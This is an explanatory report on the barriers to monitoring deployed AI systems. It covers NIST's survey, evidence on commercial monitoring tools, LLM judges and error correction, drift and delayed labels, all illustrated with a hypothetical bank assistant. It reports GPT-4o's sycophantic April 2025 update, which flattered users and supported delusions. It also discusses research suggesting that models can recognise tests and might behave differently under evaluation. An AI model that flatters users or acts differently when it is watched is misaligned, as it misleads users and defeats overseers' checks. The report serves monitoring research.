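# Barriers to monitoring AI systems after deployment

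## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves once people use it for real work. Developers now commonly test AI systems before release, under conditions that the testers control. Most people in the field agree that someone should keep checking the systems after release, but the methods are new and the vocabulary is not yet settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a broad survey by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), collects and sorts the obstacles that practitioners and researchers name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement and technical standards, published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4.

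Rao and colleagues define post-deployment monitoring broadly. "Post-deployment" covers the period after an AI system goes into at least partial working operation, including a pilot with a few hundred customers. "Monitoring" covers any type of measurement, continuous or occasional, of the system itself and the components that interact with it directly. It doesn't cover measuring how many firms have adopted AI or how AI affects wages. They wrote mainly with generative AI in mind (systems that produce text, images or code), though they think the concepts also apply to other machine learning.

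Defined this broadly, monitoring overlaps with pre-release evaluation, auditing and incident reporting. Pre-release evaluation uses many of the same measurements, but on a system that nobody yet depends on and with inputs that the testers chose. An audit is usually a bounded examination, often by outsiders, of whether a system or an organisation meets some stated requirement, whereas monitoring continues between audits and is mostly done by the people who run the system. This distinction follows ordinary usage and is not sharp. Participants in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and Rao and colleagues leave the question open. Incident reporting means telling others about an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Monitoring may be how the event was discovered, and a monitoring team can learn from reports elsewhere what to look for.

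### Why testing before release is not enough

A hypothetical bank has a customer-service assistant on its website. A software vendor built the assistant on a model that another company trained, and customers have one million conversations with it each month. Before launch, the vendor tested the assistant on several thousand questions with known answers, and it did well.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so passing a test once does not show that it will always answer correctly. Suppose a bank's AI assistant explains the overdraft fee correctly 99 times in 100. A test that asks once will almost certainly record a pass, but if 5,000 customers ask the question in a month, about 50 of them will get a wrong answer. Asking each test question a few hundred times would expose this fault before launch, though it would make testing more expensive. Variability is therefore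 a reason to test more, but it does not by itself show that testing must continue after release.

Real users are the stronger reason to monitor the system. They paste in half a bank statement, change language in mid-sentence, or try to talk the assistant into waiving a charge, and the test writers could only guess which of these would be common. One workshop participant observed that the stakes also change if the users turn out to be children or doctors. Rao and colleagues list problems that surfaced only after release, including the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which the company had to explain publicly in April 2025, and the case of an airline, in a position very close to the bank's, that had to answer for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger.

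The vendor's test score applies to the assistant and the conditions it was tested in, and both can change after the test. The bank might launch a savings account, interest rates might move, the developer might replace the model, or a wave of fraud might send thousands of frightened customers to the chat window in one week.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Rao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Needham and colleagues, who found that large language models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Rao and colleagues claim only that this finding raises a suspicion, since a model could recognize a test without acting differently. If the suspicion is right, better test questions would not solve the problem unless the model could no longer tell them from real ones.

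NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that software scores, acknowledges some of these limits. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends these benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and rates them as less effective for tasks that are subjective, changing or have a human in the loop. Conversations with bank customers fall into the second group because a human takes part throughout. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, concedes that consistent practices for benchmark testing are only beginning to emerge. NIST has gone further on security. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented the proof as support for a move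 to continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). The proof bears on whether monitoring is necessary but does not establish what the bank should measure.

Pre-release testing has a major advantage over monitoring because testers know the right answers in advance and can stop a bad system before any customer uses it. After launch, nobody has written down the right answers for most of the system's million conversations.

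### What there is to measure

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. At the bank they might come out like this.

| Category | Guiding question | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of fee questions that get a correct answer |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages |
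| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its quality high? | How many customers give up and telephone instead |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract another customer's details |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to the relevant rules? | Whether loan answers include the disclosures that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | How often, across all customers, the assistant steers people towards borrowing |

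Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A wrong overdraft fee is a failure of functionality, and depending on the country it may also be a compliance failure. The last category also conflicts slightly with a definition that leaves out societal indicators, so they limit it to properties of the system that have wide downstream effects. The bank can count how often its assistant recommends a loan, and leave economists to study whether a whole town ends up deeper in debt.

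The exact number of categories, six, is not very important. NIST staff drafted a first set of categories from 23 papers, and separately gave the abstracts to three language models, telling them that about six categories should be enough. The staff then revised the combined result based on feedback from workshop participants.

### The value chain behind one assistant

A model's value chain consists of the organisations and people between the model and its effects. In the bank's case, the developer is the company that trained the model. A host, typically a cloud provider, runs the model on its machines. The vendor, or application builder, wrote the assistant's instructions, connected it to the bank's documents and sold the result. The bank is the deployer because it uses the assistant in its own service, and the customers are the users. One company can hold several of these roles, and developers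 often host their own models.

When customers complain to a bank about its AI system, the bank may not hold the records that would explain the complaint. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants discussed this problem at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. They identified model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors as parties that may control the technical records and the means of repair.

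The most plentiful signal available to anyone in this chain is telemetry, the data that a running system records about its own use and behaviour. It can include when a message arrived, how long the reply took, which documents the assistant consulted, and perhaps the text itself. Telemetry can cover all one million conversations automatically, but it rarely reveals whether an answer was right. To find that out, the bank needs ground-truth labels, which are trusted records of whether a given output was right or harmful. It gets a label when, for example, a trained employee reads a conversation and checks it against the fee schedule. The bank cares most about what these labels record, but it has them only for the conversations that somebody has checked.

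Users also provide a signal through ratings, surveys and complaints, but it is skewed. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback or answer them only when they are unhappy, so a month of bad ratings may reflect who replied rather than how well the assistant worked. Incidents are the last signal and usually the most detailed. If a customer misses a mortgage payment because the assistant gave the wrong date, the bank can investigate the case from start to finish, but only after the harm has occurred. The bank would rather find the flaw beforehand. A flaw is any condition that can lead to harm or a breach of policy, whether or not it has done so yet, such as an out-of-date table of payment dates.

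A monitor is a rule, statistical test, classifier or model that uses these signals to flag outputs or changes for attention. The bank's simplest monitor might flag every conversation in which the assistant quotes a fee that is not in the current schedule.

### Five groups of barriers

Some obstacles recur whatever an organisation monitors for. Rao and colleagues sort these into five groups: a shortage of trusted methods and tools, poor visibility and transparency between organisations, the pace of change, organisational incentives and culture, and the resources monitoring requires (money, computing and skilled staff).

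Within the groups, gaps are distinguished from barriers and open questions. A gap is an area that is under-explored or gets too little attention, such as an unstudied change in how customers ask questions after six months with the assistant. A barrier is a known obstacle to rigorous monitoring, such as a vendor contract that keeps the raw logs from the bank. An open question is one that the field has not settled, such as how often the bank should repeat its tests. The distinction matters because each needs a different response. For example, more research will not change the vendor's contract, and neither will a bigger budget settle how often the bank should test.

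The labels "barrier" and "gap" are not always applied consistently. Rao and colleagues class the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI systems as a barrier, while NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced their work, lists the same difficulty among the gaps. Rao and colleagues also warn that the types overlap. It seems safest to treat the labels as a rough guide and to ask exactly what stands in the way in each case.

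*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) instead sorts such problems by why they remain unsolved. Either scientists and engineers have not reached a consensus, or the problem involves a conflict with established risk-management frameworks, or people agree on what to do but have not done it properly. This scheme might be more useful to a bank because it separates problems that nobody yet knows how to solve from those where an agreed solution has not been properly implemented. But the survey left out monitoring and review to keep its scope manageable, so the scheme has not been tried on the obstacles that concern the bank.

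### Where NIST's list comes from

Rao and colleagues drew on a review of published work and three virtual workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop brought together 33 experts from US federal agencies, and another brought together 26 from universities, civil society and industry. The largest, with the NIST AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250 without explaining the difference. The discrepancy doesn't change any of the findings. If some people attended more than one workshop, the number of participants was below 216.

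Nobody recorded the sessions. The hosts took notes and kept the chat logs and shared documents, which is why the paper calls its quotations "near-verbatim". Two reviewers then assigned each statement to a monitoring category and a type of challenge. The paper does not report how often the two agreed, which would have been useful given how much the types of challenge overlap.

The literature review began with five papers that NIST's experts suggested, grew to the 23 behind the draft categories, and finally reached 87, with a cutoff in June 2025. The additions came largely from following citations backwards and from workshop attendees' suggestions. Three of the five starting papers have Merlin Stein or Jacob Pratt among their authors, and both also reviewed drafts of the report. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it means the workshops and the literature are not fully independent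 sources of evidence.

This kind of evidence helps identify the obstacles practitioners name. When people from federal agencies, universities and companies all complain of the same missing standards, the complaint is probably not peculiar to one organisation. But the evidence can't show how much each obstacle matters. NIST asked participants directly for gaps and barriers, so a long list was likely, and participants could mention a minor obstacle as easily as one that makes monitoring fail. Some entries also have little support. For example, only one paper is cited for the gap concerning indirect costs beyond computing.

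The mix of workshop attendees also matters. At the largest workshop, about 84 attendees described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, with some claiming more than one role. Rao and colleagues also counted how often each monitoring category came up. Human factors took a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security took a smaller share. They suggest that this could be a sign of too little research on human factors, but it could equally reflect who attended and what the moderators asked.

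Rao and colleagues present their main contribution as documenting challenges and expert views. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026), a legal commentary, attributes to their report the finding that no validated methodologies for monitoring currently exist. Rao and colleagues call the methodologies "nascent", which is a weaker claim. The difference matters because, as Gauci explains, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they reach the market. Providers would find it hard to meet this duty well with immature methods, and they could not show that they had met it if there were no valid methods at all.

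### What NIST has issued since

As of late November 2026, NIST does not appear to have followed the report with guidance on how to monitor a deployed system. The nearest thing is a second workshop report, a bulletin published on 2 November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting on AI incidents, which drew more than 400 participants, and lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) The plans include a possible update of NIST's guidance on managing computer logs to cover telemetry from AI systems, but none of the proposed documents has a deadline, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

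The agency's other recent publications cover related subjects. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies released ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, act against their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these apply to incidents during training and evaluation, so they would not cover an assistant already in use. In November NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems. Later that month, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requested comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from an AI system's help. A bank that wanted official US instructions for monitoring its assistant would still have to assemble them itself.

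## Monitoring tools and the evidence that they work

A bank can already buy software to monitor its AI assistant. Whether it should trust the software depends on three properties. The software should be valid, meaning that it measures what the bank cares about. It should be reliable, meaning that it gives about the same result when it measures the same conversations twice. And someone other than the seller should have checked it on a system in live use, because a tool can do well on a tidy test set and still do badly on conversations with real customers. Having one property does not guarantee the others. For example, a monitor that approves every conversation is perfectly reliable but detects no problems.

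Rao and colleagues report that a participant in NIST's workshops asked whether commercial monitoring tools were available, and then added, "Has anyone assessed them?"

### How much testing the tools have had

The best answer so far comes from *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a November 2026 review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, who work at two Australian universities. They screened about 7,000 search results, followed citations from the ones they kept, and ended with 94 sources. Of these, 37 are academic publications and 57 are "gray literature", mostly preprints and the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools.

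Sixteen of the sources describe what practitioners do, and the remaining 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 offer no formal evaluation. Another 24 report offline or controlled tests, 22 on a fixed dataset and two with practitioners in a study. Only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

The nine live evaluations may not all have been independent. Industry practitioners carried out six and academics three, but the review does not record whether the evaluators had also built the tool. In some of the six, companies were probably testing their own software.

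The evidence is weakest for generative AI systems like the bank's assistant. Of the 50 sources that cover generative AI, 33 are tool websites. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise claims to have monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. These figures may be accurate, but they measure sales and traffic, so a bank can't infer from them how many wrong answers a tool would catch. Sentry's claim that incidents get resolved 20–30% faster is more useful to a buyer, but it also comes from the seller, and no formal evaluation supports it.

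A tool with no published evaluation may still work, and vendors or their customers may have tested it privately. The reviewers excluded methods that had only benchmark results and no sign of use by practitioners, so the 24 understates how much laboratory testing exists. They also left out vendor pages whose terms restrict research use and looked at only the first 200 Google results. Two reviewers each extracted data from half of the sources, so no second person checked most of the classifications. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the search seems unlikely to have missed a large body of live tests.

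### Partial views of one system

Naveed and colleagues divide an AI system into five layers. At the bank, the preprocessing layer loads the fee schedule and other documents into the store that the assistant searches. The inference layer turns a customer's question into an answer. The agentic layer covers planning and the use of tools, such as looking up a balance. The serving infrastructure of machines and networks sits below these three layers, and the application and business layer, which includes whether customers' problems get solved, sits above them. None of the 94 sources covers monitoring at all five layers, and only eight cover it at four.

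Suppose the bank raises its overdraft fee and the update to the document store silently fails. The assistant keeps quoting the old fee because its documents still list it. A monitor on the inference layer that compares answers with their source documents will pass these answers, and the infrastructure monitor will show no fault. The problem first appears at the application layer, as complaints, and someone then has to trace it by hand to the failed update.

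The finding about five layers is a little less serious than it sounds, because the agentic layer exists only in generative systems that plan and use tools. An ordinary fraud-scoring model may have only four layers to monitor, while an assistant that looks up accounts has all five. The broadest products in the review are five commercial platforms that cover four layers each, and the reviewers cite at least three of them (Arize AI, Coralogix and Superwise) as examples of claims without a formal evaluation.

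The review also counts how many of its sources report each difficulty and how many offer an approach that addresses it. The two counts are independent, so an approach can address a difficulty that few sources report.

| Difficulty | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the root cause across components | 31 | "Only a few" |
| Organisational and skill gaps | 30 | 10 |
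| Deciding between trade-offs, such as coverage against cost | 19 | 9 |
| Missing ground-truth labels | 15 | 8 |
| Adapting monitors to a particular use | 13 | 6 |
| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |
| No accepted standards | 9 | 2 |
| Recognising and measuring drift | 9 | 18 |
| Monitoring output that is hard to interpret or act on | 8 | 30 |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |

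Developers of monitoring tools have mostly worked on well-defined technical problems such as drift, for which statistical tests already exist. Their tools offer much less help with working out why something went wrong or who should deal with it. A bank that buys a typical tool will probably learn that customers' questions have changed since last month. Its own staff will still have to check whether the answers have got worse, because the questions can change without affecting the quality of the answers.

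There are two reasons to treat these counts with some caution. A source counts as addressing a difficulty if it deals with any one aspect of it, so a count of 30 does not mean that the problem is solved. Also, about two-thirds of the 260 recorded mentions of difficulties come from papers and web pages that present a tool, and their writers have some reason to emphasize the problems that the tool is meant to fix. The rest come from interviews, surveys and other studies of practitioners.

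### How one language model grades another

The bank cannot pay people to read a million conversations a month. Vendors of monitoring tools for generative AI therefore rely heavily on LLM judges, language models that grade an AI system's output.

At the bank, staff might start by writing a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the answer states the current fee". Software would then send each conversation to the judge with the rubric and, ideally, the fee schedule. The judge would return a verdict, usually with a short reason. The software would add up the verdicts, and a dashboard would show that, say, 8% of answers were bad. Trained employees would then grade a sample of the same conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and somebody would compare the two. A busy team could skip this comparison and still have a working dashboard, but it wouldn't know whether the 8% was accurate.

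*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, summarises several known biases of LLM judges. When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. Judges also favour text they generated themselves, and later work suggests that they give better marks to familiar text in general. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) add a bias towards wordy answers and warn that developers can pass errors in human annotations on to the judge. They recommend using a judge from a different model family than the system it grades. A bank could easily break this rule without knowing it if its vendor built both the assistant and the judge on the same developer's model.

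The dental study also cites the result that made LLM judges popular. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. In newer comparisons with experts, agreement ranges from near-perfect to none. Many of these comparisons report kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

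One of the best results for automated judges comes from *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that deal with the aftermath of a computer break-in. A security expert graded ten runs on each of 60 rubric checkpoints without seeing the judges' results. The weighted kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.94, and the judges were slightly stricter, which is the safer way to err. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled whether AI responses contained particular undesirable behaviours. The judge agreed with them almost as often (86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71) as they agreed with each other (88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76).

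LLM judges have done less well in medicine. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) asked leading models to repeat comparisons that clinical specialists had already made. The models generally picked the same overall winner as the specialists but ranked the rest differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the strictest independent clinician judged that 52% of a small sample of AI responses handled uncertainty appropriately. All four LLM judges put the share 14 to 32 percentage points higher. The gap was smaller against the most lenient clinician, but a hospital that relied on these judges would have thought its system safer than its strictest reviewer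 did.

Law also looks difficult, though the evidence is limited. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models assessed explanations of human-rights court outcomes and reached at best "fair" agreement with a legal expert (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). Their verdicts on the same document often diverged. The sample was 30 documents, and the comparison used one expert.

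Results conflict on whether adding more judges helps. The dental study cites work in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did. But when the clinical researchers pooled their judges, the average correlation with the specialists fell to −0.067, about what a random ranking would produce. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then make those mistakes look more credible. The bank can therefore treat agreement among judges as evidence of reliability, but only weak evidence of validity.

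It is also unclear what a judge should be compared with, because experts disagree. According to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, two physicians rating the same material commonly differ by 30–40% or more. Some researchers conclude that judges can outperform individual experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, compared with 58% agreement between experts. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while the experts' average correlation with one another was 0.158.

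These comparisons make the judge look somewhat better than it is. Averaging 16 people's judgments removes much of their individual noise, so almost any sensible grader will agree with the average more than two of the 16 agree with each other. The 68% has a confidence interval of 54–80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The experts also agree so little that matching them isn't much of an achievement.

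Judges seem to do best when the rubric specifies something checkable. In the managerial study, for example, the correlation rose above 0.89 on whether answers respected the stated constraints. The studies used different models, subjects and statistics, so this is only a plausible interpretation. If it holds, the bank could let a judge check answers to fee questions but should keep people involved in deciding whether the assistant pushes customers towards loans. The bank would also have to keep rechecking the judge, because Naveed and colleagues conclude that the reliability of judges under changing live conditions is still weakly evaluated.

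### Correcting the judge's count

If the bank knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the total. It needs two numbers from the sample that employees graded. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it leaves alone. The judge's flags come from two places: bad answers that it caught, and good answers that it flagged by mistake. So

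flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose the judge flags 8% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate of bad conversations is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. Out of a million conversations, 40,000 are bad. The judge catches 32,000 of them and wrongly flags 48,000 good ones, so most of its flags are false alarms.

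*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this kind of correction to judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Its example is a judge that wrongly passes 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly fails 10% of correct ones. Raw scores from such a judge are too high for bad systems and too low for good ones. An AI system that got every answer wrong would score 30%, and one that got every answer right would score 90%.

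The correction works only while the judge's error rates hold. Suppose the vendor updates the judge and its specificity falls from 95% to 93%. The assistant has not changed, and 4% of its answers are still bad, but the judge now flags about 9.9% of conversations, a rise of nearly a quarter. If the bank applies the old correction, it gets a true rate of about 6.6%, and staff may look for a fault in the assistant that doesn't exist. The old correction can also produce a rate that is too low. If the flagged rate falls below 5%, the result is negative, which at least shows that something is wrong.

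A small sample can leave the estimate of the true rate very uncertain. If the bank estimated the specificity of 95% from 200 good conversations, the real value could easily lie anywhere between about 92% and 98%. Holding the other figures fixed, a specificity of 92% gives a true rate of zero, and 98% gives 7.7%, nearly twice the bank's estimate of 4%. Grading several thousand conversations would narrow the range but take more staff time.

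*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) offers a checklist for reporting such figures. Evaluators should state whether a score is raw or corrected, how large the human-graded calibration set was, and what the confidence interval covers. They should also justify using one calibration for several models. This would matter to the bank as soon as the developer replaced the model behind the assistant, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new model's answers. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

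No formula can correct for a fault that the human graders weren't looking for. If the rubric covers only fees, the corrected rate measures only errors about fees, even when the sample is large.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It released the update on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and explained its withdrawal on 29 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the update as an attempt to improve the model's default personality and make it feel more intuitive and effective. The update instead made the model "overly flattering or agreeable", and OpenAI returned users to an earlier version.

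OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a statement copied on its community forum, that it shapes its models partly with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that in this update it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Thumbs ratings are easy to collect in large numbers and, with enough users, probably quite stable. But they record whether a person liked an answer, and people often like being told they are right. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a model that praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions. A user who enjoyed the praise would have had little reason to press thumbs-down. The ratings may have measured approval accurately, and the mistake was to treat approval as a sign of quality. Collecting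 more ratings would not have helped. A developer that trains on ratings also makes them less useful as an independent check.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after what VentureBeat calls widespread reports. This could count as a success for monitoring, at least in NIST's broad sense of the word, but it depended on a huge public audience quickly noticing the change and complaining. The bank has fewer users, and a customer may well be pleased when the assistant agrees that a charge was unfair. The problem would appear weeks later, when the bank refused the refund.

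OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably a more valid measure, but it takes months to accumulate, so it cannot stop a bad update in its first week. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the main lesson of OpenAI's longer postmortem was that developers should test for problems of behaviour and personality as they would for any other safety risk. For the bank, that would mean adding flattery to the rubric before anyone complained about it. The account of what went wrong is OpenAI's own, and outsiders cannot see how the company weighted its feedback.

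### Whether monitoring can be standardised

A shared standard could spare each bank from having to work all this out alone. The usual objection, which Rao and colleagues list among the barriers, is that monitoring depends too much on how a system is used. They cite Srikumar and colleagues, who say that the effectiveness of monitoring measures varies between sectors, and Tamkin and colleagues, who caution that patterns found with Anthropic's usage-analysis tool Clio may not apply to other AI systems. A workshop participant complained that every use case had its own logic for generating metrics, which stopped their organisation from building a common monitoring platform.

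The objection holds for some measures but not others. A wrong overdraft fee and a missed drug allergy need different rubrics and should not share one acceptable error rate. But outages and response times can be measured the same way at a bank and a hospital, and sensitivity and specificity have the same definitions in every sector. The lack of agreed rules for building metrics, which the participant complained about, is a problem that a standard would be meant to fix.

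Organisations can share a procedure even when they can't share a metric. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built such a procedure for outside assessors. It consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each group involved, a rubric of good practice at every stage from the initial idea to monitoring, and a template for the final report. They applied it to two very different systems, a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems particular to each.

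This is early evidence. The researchers applied the procedure themselves, and the outside check was six expert interviews. They also don't claim to have shown that a good process causes good results. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, propose a similar division for health care. Every application would go through the same three methods (fixed-answer tests, LLM judges and expert review), and each application's team would set its own passing thresholds according to the clinical risk. They don't test whether the framework catches more faults than other approaches.

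Existing documents also mostly standardise process. Kim and colleagues point to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 from the International Organization for Standardization, and SR 11-7, US guidance on managing model risk. They observe that all three are mainly for organisations that want to govern their own systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work but does not set, for example, the share of fee questions that a bank's chatbot may get wrong.

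International standards also fit imperfectly with the monitoring duty in the EU's AI Act. López-Dávila, whom Rao and colleagues cite, assessed several ISO standards and found that they define an AI system differently from the Act, so a firm that follows them cannot assume it has met its European duties. NIST has not yet issued monitoring guidance that would fill the gap.

Kemell and colleagues, also cited in the NIST report, suspect that some of the missing monitoring methods already exist in research that was framed differently. The correction for LLM judges supports this suspicion, because epidemiologists have long used the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

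Two banks could follow a shared procedure faithfully but write different rubrics, so that nobody could compare their error rates. A bank could also follow it and measure only whether customers were pleased. A modest reporting standard might therefore be the most useful place to start, since it would at least expose such choices. Under the checklist for LLM judges, if the bank published "4% bad answers", it would also have to report that the figure was corrected, that it was based on 200 good conversations graded by staff, and that the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 8%.

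## Rare errors, missing labels and false alarms

Even if the bank writes a sensible rubric, calibrates its judge and reports the uncertainty properly, it may be unable to tell whether the assistant has become worse since last month. One reason is that the cheapest monitors detect changes, whether or not the answers have got worse. The rest of the difficulty comes mostly from the arithmetic of rare events and repeated tests, which affects good monitors as well as bad ones.

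### Drift and falling performance

Practitioners use the word "drift" for several different changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a position paper about clinical AI, distinguishes them. Covariate shift, or input drift, is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. Concept drift is a change in that relation while the inputs stay the same, as when a new medical guideline alters which patients need treatment. Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, such as the rise in flu every winter.

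A fall in performance is different from drift, because a system can keep performing well despite drift or get worse without it. The bank might see the following combinations of the two.

| Event | Do the questions change? | Do the right answers change? | Does the assistant get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students arrive in September and ask about student accounts, which the assistant knows well | Yes | No | No |
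| The bank extends the deadline for disputing a card payment and updates the assistant's documents the same day | No | Yes | No |
| The bank extends the deadline but forgets to update the documents | No | Yes | Yes |
| The vendor rewrites the assistant's instructions, and it starts to misread questions about joint accounts | No | No | Yes |

A monitor that compares this month's questions with last month's would raise a false alarm about the students and miss both cases in which customers get bad answers. Checking answers against ground-truth labels would catch those two cases, though it wouldn't reveal the cause. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by some of the same Australian researchers, explains that labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so drift serves as a proxy for performance.

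Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, shows the proxy failing in both directions on a public set of about 590,000 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The fraud model's performance was measured by its F1 score, which combines the share of fraud it catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. In one simulation, Solozobov added random noise to three input columns. The input monitor gave its worst possible reading from the first month, but the F1 score was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. The noise did visible damage only later. In another simulation, Solozobov left the inputs unchanged and relabelled a growing share of fraudulent transactions as legitimate. The F1 score fell from 0.162 to 0.008 over five months, while every label-free signal stayed the same as it had been without the relabelling.

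*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation built from a survey of mental health among technology workers. The model predicted whether a person had sought treatment, and it relied heavily on how much the person's condition interfered with work. The simulation gradually weakened the link between interference and seeking treatment without changing the distribution of the inputs. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Two of the three kinds of input monitor gave no useful warning. The third raised an alert at 14 of the 21 steps, but the distribution of the inputs had not changed, so these were false alarms caused by checking 22 columns at once.

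Both sets of results follow largely from logic, because a monitor that doesn't use outcome data can't detect a change in outcomes alone. The simulations show how much damage can go undetected as a result. Neither set shows how often this happens in practice, and Solozobov's fraud model was deliberately simple and performed poorly from the start.

Conversely, performance alone is a poor guide to whether a model's inputs have drifted. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) found this when it tested three detection methods on chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged. It also found that detection depends heavily on sample size and on the patients' features. A model whose accuracy looks steady may therefore be working on a quite different population from the one it was tested on. A hospital would probably want to know about such a change,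 even if it turned out to be harmless.

Dolin and colleagues point out that average performance can also hide a problem in a small group. Suppose 5% of the bank's conversations are in Spanish, and the share of bad answers in those conversations doubles from 4% to 8%. The overall rate rises only from 4% to 4.2%.

An alarm therefore needs interpretation before anyone acts on it. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), a study of chest X-ray monitoring, examines what has changed and what action is justified when monitors of different signals disagree. A change in customers' questions is a good reason for the bank to label more conversations, but by itself it is a weak reason to switch the assistant off.

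### Labels that arrive late or never

If labels were plentiful, the bank could skip most of this and track the share of wrong answers. Dolin and colleagues call labels "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment, and these are different problems. The bank learns of some errors within seconds, when a customer replies that the fee is wrong. It learns of a wrong mortgage date after the customer has missed a payment. A customer whom the assistant steered into an unsuitable loan may never find out, and then the bank gets no label unless a trained employee happens to read the conversation. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) calls these three kinds of delay immediate, delayed and infinite.

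Hospitals face the same range of delays. *Validation is not enough* (2026) lists how long labels take for several clinical systems already in use. For the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, a confirmed diagnosis typically takes days to weeks because someone has to code the case or review the patient's chart. A transfer to intensive care shows up within hours or days, but it also depends on hospital policy, so it measures sepsis less directly.

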